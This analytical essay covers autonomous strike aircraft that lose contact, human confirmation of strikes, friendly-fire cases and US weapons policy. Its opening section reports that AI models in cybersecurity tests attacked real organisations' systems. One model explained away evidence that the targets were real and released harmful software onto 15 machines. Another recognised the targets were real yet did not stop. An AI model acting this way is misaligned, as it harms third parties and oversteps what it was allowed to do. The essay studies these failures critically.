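Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's AI models broke into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests asked each model to find a piece of secret information on another machine in an invented network. The instructions set no limits on where to look and said the environment was a simulation with no internet access. However, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. The models treated the real systems they reached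 as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Six runs led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation. Dividing six by 141,006 doesn't give the rate at which the models mistook reality for simulation, because most runs may never have come near a real outside system.

The three models responded differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

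- **Claude Opus 4.7**, the oldest, carried out the four runs against one organisation. In each run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. It didn't stop in any of the four.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then talked itself out of this. It didn't recognise some genuine security certificates, and it took the date on the machines, which was in 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. It released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and when outside programs began to respond, it took them for scripted characters in the test.
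- **An unreleased research model** went after real targets for most of its run. It then found that a machine it had broken into belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real in five of the six runs, but it stopped in only one. Detecting a mistake and acting on it are separate abilities, and Opus 4.7 would have scored well on a test that measured only detection.

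Mythos 5 shows how reasoning can protect a false belief. Once it had accepted that there was no internet, it explained away each piece of contrary evidence. Planning software on the aircraft could do the same after a commander has entered "no friendly troops in the corridor". If the camera then shows friendly markings, the software might conclude that the enemy has painted them on. A machine in Rakow's framework would have to treat what it was told as knowledge. Nothing in the account suggests that Mythos 5 had to, but it held on to its false belief in much the same way.

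Anthropic points out that the latest of the three models behaved best, but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. That warning matters because the models faced different tasks and different clues, and four of the six runs repeated one task with one model. Anthropic also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it has an obvious interest in that judgement. It was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

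### What alarms and monitors can catch

An out-of-distribution alarm is a check meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. A simple version uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. If the scores for every known category are low, the picture probably shows something new, and the software does not classify it. This should work well for a picture of a fishing boat, but it may not work for a friendly armoured carrier, which can score as high for "enemy armour" as a real enemy vehicle.

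Every alarm misses some unfamiliar objects and goes off for some familiar ones. Without a better alarm, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose that, with no alarm, the aircraft would strike 1,000 vehicles, 980 of them enemy armour and 20 friendly carriers. The table uses invented rates and the earlier gain of 10 for a correct strike.

| Alarm setting | Friendly carriers struck | Enemy vehicles spared | Total loss if a wrong strike costs 1,000 | Total loss if it costs 100 |
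|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 20 | 0 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Catches 80% of carriers, 5% false alarms | 4 | 49 | 4,490 | 890 |
| Catches 95% of carriers, 20% false alarms | 1 | 196 | 2,960 | 2,060 |

The sensitive setting is best if a wrong strike carries a penalty of 1,000, but it is slightly worse than no alarm at all if the penalty is 100. The choice of alarm, like the threshold for a strike, therefore depends on how much a wrong strike matters. Even with the sensitive alarm, one carrier is struck. These rates would also hold only for the kinds of vehicle used to measure them, so a developer who tests the alarm on boats and buses will report a much better catch rate than the aircraft would achieve on carriers.

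Consistency checks compare things that ought to agree, such as the position from a satellite receiver and the position estimated from motion sensors. They run continuously, so even a low false-alarm rate adds up. At one comparison a second, an aircraft makes 6,600 comparisons in 110 minutes, and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each would produce an average of between six and seven per flight. Engineers will be tempted to loosen the check to reduce these alarms, but it would then miss more real errors. If the motion sensors can drift by 600 metres an hour, the check has to allow a difference of 400 metres after 40 minutes, so a false signal that shifts the aircraft by 300 metres would pass. Comparing the ground below with stored pictures, which on the Tomahawk was accurate to about 10 metres, could reveal the shift, provided the ground hadn't changed.

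An independent monitor, such as the separate check that Oktenli wants, helps most when it doesn't start from the machine's assumptions. In the Anthropic case, Mythos 5 published software to a registry whose security system did not assume that the internet was a simulation. The registry removed the software automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic's review identified all three incidents within a day, but it began in late July and the earliest incident dated from April. The company lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

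A monitor on an aircraft would need to act before a missile is launched. It would also have to work independently on board, since nobody outside can report a mistake while the link is down. For the corridor, this might mean a receiver for identification signals from friendly vehicles, connected directly to the processor that controls weapon release, so that a signal would block the shot whatever the planning software had concluded. The receiver would not protect a friendly unit that had switched off its transmitter to hide from the enemy, or farmers, who don't carry one.

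### A test that could settle it

An army can test whether a particular system can detect when its conclusions are unreliable, at least in the conditions the testers think of. They would fix the software and its thresholds in advance, then test it with places, seasons and vehicle types that the developers had never used for training or adjustment, keeping these secret until the day of the test. For every object, they would record the software's conclusion and confidence, whether an alarm went off and whether the system would have fired. Recording the firing decision would reveal whether the system detects a problem but would fire anyway.

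Testers would have to report results separately for familiar scenes, changed scenes, deliberate deception and outdated information, because a good average could hide a failure in any of them. In the deception tests, a team playing the enemy should be free to adapt after each trial, because a fixed set of decoys would show only how well the software handles those decoys.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the machine's high-confidence judgements are wrong, testers need 299 trials without an error, or 473 with at most one error. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, they need 2,995 without an error. They need that many in each condition, and the trials must be independent, so 300 frames of one tractor from one pass count as little more than one trial.

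A developer has little reason to pay for all this unless a buyer demands it. ARI wants Congress to require developers to disclose their tests, the range of their training data and the known ways their systems fail before the Pentagon awards a contract. Disclosure would be most useful if it included the miss and false-alarm rates for each condition and described the scenes that produced them.

Failing such a test would prove that the machine can make confident errors without catching them, but passing would be weaker evidence that it can catch them, because the next war may bring conditions that nobody thought to include. If the testers cancel a strike while the aircraft is jammed, it can't detect the cancellation from anything it sees or measures, so it can pass that part of the test only if its permission to strike has already expired.

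## Whether human confirmation catches the mistake

A person who has to approve a strike may catch a mistake that the software can't detect. The earlier calculation of when asking for confirmation is worth the delay assumed that the person would approve only one wrong strike in five. Nobody has published the actual rate for an armed aircraft, but inquiries into real shootdowns and a few experiments show what raises or lowers it.

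### The Patriot crews of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. These incidents, cited earlier as evidence that people can halt a faulty weapon, also show that a human check may achieve little before the first shot.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the battery can't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

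The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the object's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically if an aircraft is friendly, and got no answer. The object met every criterion for a hostile missile, so they fired, killing both airmen.

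The crew's check added almost nothing because it repeated the computer's check. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The classification criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

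The crew who were supposed to confirm the target lacked information, available elsewhere, that could have exposed the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the wider air picture, and they hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The British board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

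The British board says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two sources may be timing different parts of the engagement. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004).

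The standby order that followed this loss was supposed to give commanders a "second look" before any launch. After interference produced the false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters lifted the order. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the first one to become ready fired automatically. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A person did have to act before the launch, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that lifting the standby order would work as an order to fire.

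An Army board recommended reprimanding this officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the board found the system's largely automatic operation poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers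 had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air "have atrophied".

As an immediate remedy after the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of use. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have caused.

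The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, taught crews how to question the computer's classifications and put incidents like those of 2003 into their training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. He doubts that more training would be enough. The general who asked for his study described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert under such conditions.

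### Crews who got it wrong without the computer's help

People also make mistakes when the machine's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while members of the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a fighter. The crew still had to identify the aircraft from those data, and they misread them.

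The *Vincennes* shootdown is weak evidence against human confirmation, however, because no machine had proposed the attack. A person who can only approve or refuse a machine's proposals can't start a mistaken strike of their own. If the Navy had required the crew and a classifier to agree before firing, and the classifier had identified the plane correctly, the airliner would have survived.

The most famous case of a person rejecting a machine's warning came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds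 as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's first reason relied on knowledge of strategy that wasn't built into the software, and the radar was a separate source of information. His distrust is harder to assess, because the same attitude would have made him doubt a real attack. People remember him because he was right, so an army can't use his case to estimate how often such doubts are justified.

In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew had marked the two jets as unknown and believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's IFF had been failing, but the sailors on duty didn't know that, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18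 Super Hornet*. They took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence that the jets weren't friendly, as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. Investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

The aftermath also weakens the argument that people can quickly stop a mistake. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A third jet had become a target, though the ship didn't fire at it.

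In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a fighter is suspected of shooting them down. If so, having a pilot in the firing aircraft did not prevent the mistake.

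### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Shootdowns that lead to inquiries are a biased sample, because there is rarely an inquiry when a crew correctly overrules a computer. Experiments can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss. Most test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or for its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

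In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they each judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each one. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

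People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Telling people that the adviser had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Harder rounds raised it by three to four points, but time pressure may not explain the whole increase because these rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

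Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. They also could not have known that the advice was no more accurate than chance.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of cases and the public in 23%, according to the paper's summary tables. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was still in training (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction.

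Kahn and colleagues take this as some evidence that military education improves people's judgement of when to trust AI. But the cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, so they had fewer wrong answers to change. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were not tested under the fatigue or fear of attack that can occur in combat.

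The study's most useful figure for confirming strikes is how often people followed wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice, so they switched in about 18% of the trials where the AI was wrong. Anyone whose first answer was wrong would also have agreed with the wrong advice. If the public's first answers were right 52% of the time, as in practice, then 48% started out wrong and another 18% became wrong. About two-thirds of the AI's mistakes would then have got past the human, far more than the 18% from switching alone. Trained operators should do much better.

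A highly accurate machine may make human confirmation less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An operator who has approved 199 correct strikes in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Seconds per target and machines per person

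An operator also has to divide attention among all the machines that may need approval. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

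Suppose each armed aircraft needs confirmation once every five minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Each aircraft takes up 10% of an operator's time, so seven aircraft reach the 70% limit. If the army cuts the check to 10 seconds, one person can supervise 21 aircraft, but may no longer have time to look at anything but the machine's recommendation.

Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was whether the target was a man. The sources put the system's error rate at about 10%. If the checks worked this way, officers could notice when the system had marked a woman,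 but not when it had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military definitions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, also think the account of checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was choosing that level, which is closer to authorisation than to confirmation.

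### When a yes carries information

A confirmation is useful only if the human is less likely to approve a wrong strike than a right one. In the earlier notation, h is the chance that the human approves a right strike, f the chance that the human approves a wrong one, and p the chance that the machine is right. After a yes,

new odds that the strike is right = old odds × h/f,

where the odds are p/(1 − p). An operator who approves everything has h = f = 1, so the odds stay the same. The table keeps h at 0.95.

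| Share of wrong strikes approved (f) | If p was 0.9 before | If p was 0.995 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.9997 |
| 0.2 | 0.977 | 0.9989 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.9974 |
| 0.8 | 0.914 | 0.9958 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.9950 |

If a machine is right 90% of the time, meeting the earlier strike threshold of 0.990 requires a human who approves fewer than about one in 12 of its wrong strikes.

Four conditions help to keep f low. The most important is that the human has **information the machine lacks**. Suppose the software mistakes 100 friendly carriers in the corridor for enemy armour, and 80 of them would look like enemy armour to anyone who saw the same picture. Even a careful operator who sees only that picture will approve at least those 80. With a map of where friendly units last reported, the operator could refuse most of them.

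The display can narrow the operator's judgement further. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that software that ranks, filters and frames the data partly determines the decision before a person sees anything, and that people question it less as it proves itself. Their essay offers no measurements, but the Tornado case fits their argument, because the Patriot crew saw a symbol that already meant "missile". A person can still notice things in an image that the software wasn't built to look for, such as the church steeple that made the F-15E crew over Kosovo divert their weapon. Operators should therefore receive the image as well as its label. Even that may not be enough if all the information they receive is wrong in the same way, as it was in the reports Ramos received.

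The human also needs time, partly because the evidence may improve. A few more seconds would probably have changed the Tornado's classification. In the corridor, if the aircraft can follow a vehicle for two minutes, its operator has time to call the neighbouring battalion.

**Freedom to refuse** depends on what the operator risks by refusing. The Patriot crew thought the missile was heading for them, so holding fire meant risking their own lives. A drone operator far from the corridor doesn't face that danger, so it's easier to think the decision through and refuse. But if commanders treat each refusal as a lost target that someone has to explain, operators will learn to approve. The default matters too, because in the Patriot's automatic mode, doing nothing had the same effect as approving.

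Finally, the operator has to know what share of alarms are false, which can be high even when the software seldom errs. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the software mistook one in 10,000 friendly sorties for a missile and detected all nine real missiles. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that knew only that the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights would probably trust every alarm. Tests before the war had revealed the Patriot's classification problems, but Hawley found that the crews' training didn't include this information.

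### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of continuing by default can argue that human confirmation is often a formality. It didn't save the Tornado, it takes time that an enemy can use, and an army could put the effort into better software instead. They can also cite Hawley, who accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm crews who had to approve each shot. On this view, an aircraft that continues without confirmation after losing its link gives up very little protection.

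Those who think a system should stop when it lacks human confirmation reply that the Patriot crews failed because the Army had taught them not to question the machine. The Defense Science Board studied the same losses and asked for more human control. Training may help, judging by the cadets' results, but Hawley's account of later tests suggests that a large organisation struggles to sustain it.

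Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of confirmation. Operators have a very poor record of catching mistakes when they approve quickly from the machine's own display. There is much less evidence about operators who have separate information and a few minutes to use it, because hardly anyone has measured how well they do. Unfortunately, quick approval is easier to arrange for an aircraft on a weak link, since a jammed radio may carry one small picture but no conversation.

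Confirmation given without checking the target can also do more harm than no confirmation if engineers rely on it. The Patriot's developers assumed that operators would make up for the system's known classification errors, and according to Hawley nobody tested that assumption. An army that accepts a less accurate machine because a person will check its targets could carry out more wrong strikes than one that knows there will be no human check.

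### A trial that would decide

To find out whether confirmation adds safety, testers would replay the same missions, with known targets, first with the machine acting alone and then with three groups of operators. One group would see only the machine's picture and recommendation. Another would also know where friendly forces were and have someone to ask by radio. The third would record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Testers would vary the time allowed and the number of aircraft per operator, and count the wrong strikes approved, the right strikes refused and the targets that escaped during the wait.

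If the second group approved nearly every wrong strike, that would support those who call confirmation a ritual. The same trial could also show the third group stopping most wrong strikes without losing many real targets, which would give armies good reason to make an aircraft that has lost contact hold fire until it can reach an operator like those in the third group.

The wrong recommendations would have to be rare, as they would be in service. Distinguishing an f of 0.2 from an f of 0.5 takes about 40 wrong recommendations in each group. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, each group needs 8,000 recommendations, which 40 operators could check in under two hours at 30 seconds per recommendation. But fresh operators who know they are in a test will probably catch more mistakes than a crew at the end of a long, uneventful night, so some sessions would have to last a full shift.

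## What law and state policy require when contact is lost

An operator who recognises a mistaken strike in time can stop it only by contacting the aircraft. In 1977, governments agreed on a duty under the law of war to call off certain attacks after they have begun, but they did not settle what it requires when a weapon is choosing targets and nobody can contact it.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

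Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must also do so if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

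In the corridor, this duty protects the farmers who arrive at minute 40 but not the friendly troops, because these precautions exist for civilians and others with special protection. An army that hits its own soldiers by mistake deals with it mainly under its own military law. A farmer's presence doesn't make every strike unlawful. If a tractor passes an enemy tank, someone has to weigh the likely harm to the farmer against the value of destroying the tank, and no one at headquarters can do that while the link is down.

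The wording does not specify to whom the facts must become apparent or who must cancel the attack. The preceding paragraph of the article, by contrast, addresses people who plan or decide upon an attack.

If the facts must be apparent to a person watching the attack, the duty never arises for an aircraft that nobody is watching. An army could then avoid the duty by removing the observer, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

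The duty to cancel an attack may instead apply once someone in the chain of command knows of the danger to civilians. Suppose headquarters learns at minute 41 that farmers have entered the corridor. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law puts the duty on each party to the conflict, which must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Headquarters would have to keep transmitting and perhaps send another aircraft to relay the order, but it would not break the rule just because the jamming succeeded. The counterargument is that the army chose a weapon that keeps attacking when nobody can cancel, and could easily have chosen a different default before launch.

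Another possibility is to judge what is apparent from the aircraft's own sensors. The aircraft has no legal duties, but its designers and commander do, and they can have the software hold fire when the camera detects tractors. This protection depends on what the software can recognise. If it classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle, it will not become apparent to anyone that the target is civilian.

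### Whether limits set beforehand are enough

*Out of the Loop* (2013), by the American military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher, is an early and influential defence of autonomous weapons under existing law. They argue that even a fully autonomous weapon involves human decisions, since someone has to program its limits and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. Some such weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if a commander used them in a way that broke the rules on attacks.

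By this reasoning, a commander can prepare for link loss by meeting much of the duty before launch, choosing a place and period in which the facts are unlikely to change. A two-hour authorisation could be lawful over empty desert but might not be over a road that farmers use every day. Military practice gives this view some support, because armies have for decades fired missiles they cannot recall.

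The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the law applies to people, who must judge each attack in its particular circumstances. Limits on when and where a weapon can operate make it more predictable, but the ICRC does not consider them a substitute for a person who can stop it.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. If the aircraft's whole mission is a single attack, the commander's assessment at minute 0 covers everything that follows. If each missile is a separate attack, the commander must also have assessed the strike at minute 70, although nobody knew at minute 0 that the vehicle existed.

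The two readings give the same answer for a drone that finishes its dive onto a tank an operator marked half a minute ago. They differ when the weapon searches for a long time. In that case the definition supports the ICRC's reading, because a patrol is not an act of violence until the aircraft fires. A careful commander could still argue that the limits were tight enough to make the later strikes foreseeable. That argument would be hard to sustain in the corridor unless the commander had good reason to expect an empty road.

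Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and India are not. Customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding, still applies to non-parties. Schmitt and Thurnher write that most of the Protocol's core rules on conducting attacks reflect customary law. The United States therefore probably has some version of the duty to cancel, though it has more room to dispute the details.

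### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced the 2012 version (Department of Defense, 2012). It binds only the department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. It also excludes mines and unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover a drone that only looks for targets.

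The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a type of tank is not.

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers this definition of a target group the most significant clarification in the new text. He led the working group that drafted the original. Under the definition, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon no matter how narrow its corridor is, because its commander authorised strikes on a class of vehicle.

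| Provision in the 2023 directive | Weapons it covers | Effect when contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | No specific rule |
| Weapon must finish an engagement within set limits, or end it or get operator input | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | A weapon that can't ask has to end the engagement, but only if it can't keep to the limits |
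| Weapon engages only targets an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | It may finish an attack on a selected target but not choose a new one |
| Operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage | Operator-supervised autonomous | Operators who rely on the link can't do this |
| Senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | Autonomous, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal uses | Officials may approve a weapon that selects targets while cut off |

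#### Appropriate human judgement

The phrase about human judgement is the best-known and least precise part of the directive. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch objects that it is unclear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The phrase requires neither confirmation of each strike nor a working link. A commander who studies the corridor carefully and authorises two hours of attacks has exercised judgement, and the Pentagon could find that level appropriate or decide that a road with civilian traffic calls for more. The wording allows all three defaults, so the more specific provisions matter more for a machine that has lost contact.

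#### End the engagement or ask

The provision closest to a rule on lost contact requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other relevant limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

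The 2012 version contained only the limit on time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without bounds on time and geography. He and Human Rights Watch both note that the new version also weakened the text by dropping the requirement that the measures "ensure" this result.

When the rule applies to an aircraft that can't reach anyone, the aircraft can't ask for instructions, so it must stop. But losing contact doesn't by itself trigger the rule. At minute 40, the aircraft has 80 minutes left and is still inside the corridor, so it can finish an attack within both limits. The farmers would make a difference only if the commander had included their absence among the other constraints and the aircraft could detect them.

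The glossary also lacks an entry for "engagement" alone, though it has entries for "target selection" and "unintended engagement". An engineer could read the order to terminate as covering one vehicle and let the aircraft look for the next, provided the limits still hold, while a commander could reasonably expect the whole mission to end.

#### The deleted rule on lost communications

The 2012 version did contain a rule for link loss. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

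The 2023 version has no such sentence, though the practical change may be smaller than it looks. Scharre comments on the replacement paragraph but doesn't mention the deletion. The 2023 version still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Under the new text, a weapon can no longer avoid senior review as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone programmed to begin choosing its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would need approval unless another exception applied.

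Still, the old rule imposed a design requirement that is now gone. Under it, engineers had to show what the weapon would do when the link failed. The definition concerns what a weapon is intended to do, so it doesn't address a drone that picks a new target after jamming because of a software fault. The general provisions on testing and minimising failures cover that case, but they don't mention it specifically.

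Neither version would have prevented the corridor mission outright. Under the 2012 version, the aircraft would also have been an autonomous weapon and fallen outside the link-loss rule, and senior officials could have approved it.

#### Supervision that depends on the link

Some supervised weapons, such as those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, don't need senior review. To qualify as supervised, a weapon must be designed so that operators can stop it before unacceptable damage occurs, even if it fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

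Scharre notes that the 2012 version allowed this exception only where people were with the weapon and could physically shut it down. Since 2023, a crew may supervise the weapon over a network, and the Pentagon may, without special approval, mount such a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to defend that vehicle. Both changes make supervision more dependent on communications. If jamming cuts a crew off from a defensive gun on an uncrewed boat and the gun keeps firing, it is operating without the human supervision that justified the exception. The directive does not explicitly address this situation.

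#### Approval, waivers and monitoring

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, and since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver. The waiver covers only the approval process, so a weapon fielded under one would still have to meet the separate requirement to end an engagement or obtain operator input.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When civil society groups asked in 2023, an official refused to comment on individual weapons.

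The directive requires follow-up after autonomous weapons that go through the review enter service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about this follow-up. It describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon has broken the directive. But it gives a reason to doubt that someone would notice if conditions came to differ from those in the tests.

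### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The memorandum also ordered annual reviews to keep up with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with dates for setting up a new military command for drones, which should begin operating by October 2027, but doesn't mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. It is unknown whether a new text would restore the rule on lost communications, keep the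 requirement to stop or ask, or loosen both.

A week after the memorandum, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, arguing that a hasty rewrite risked friendly fire and civilian deaths and asking what would prevent them (Gallego, 2026). He cited the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis.

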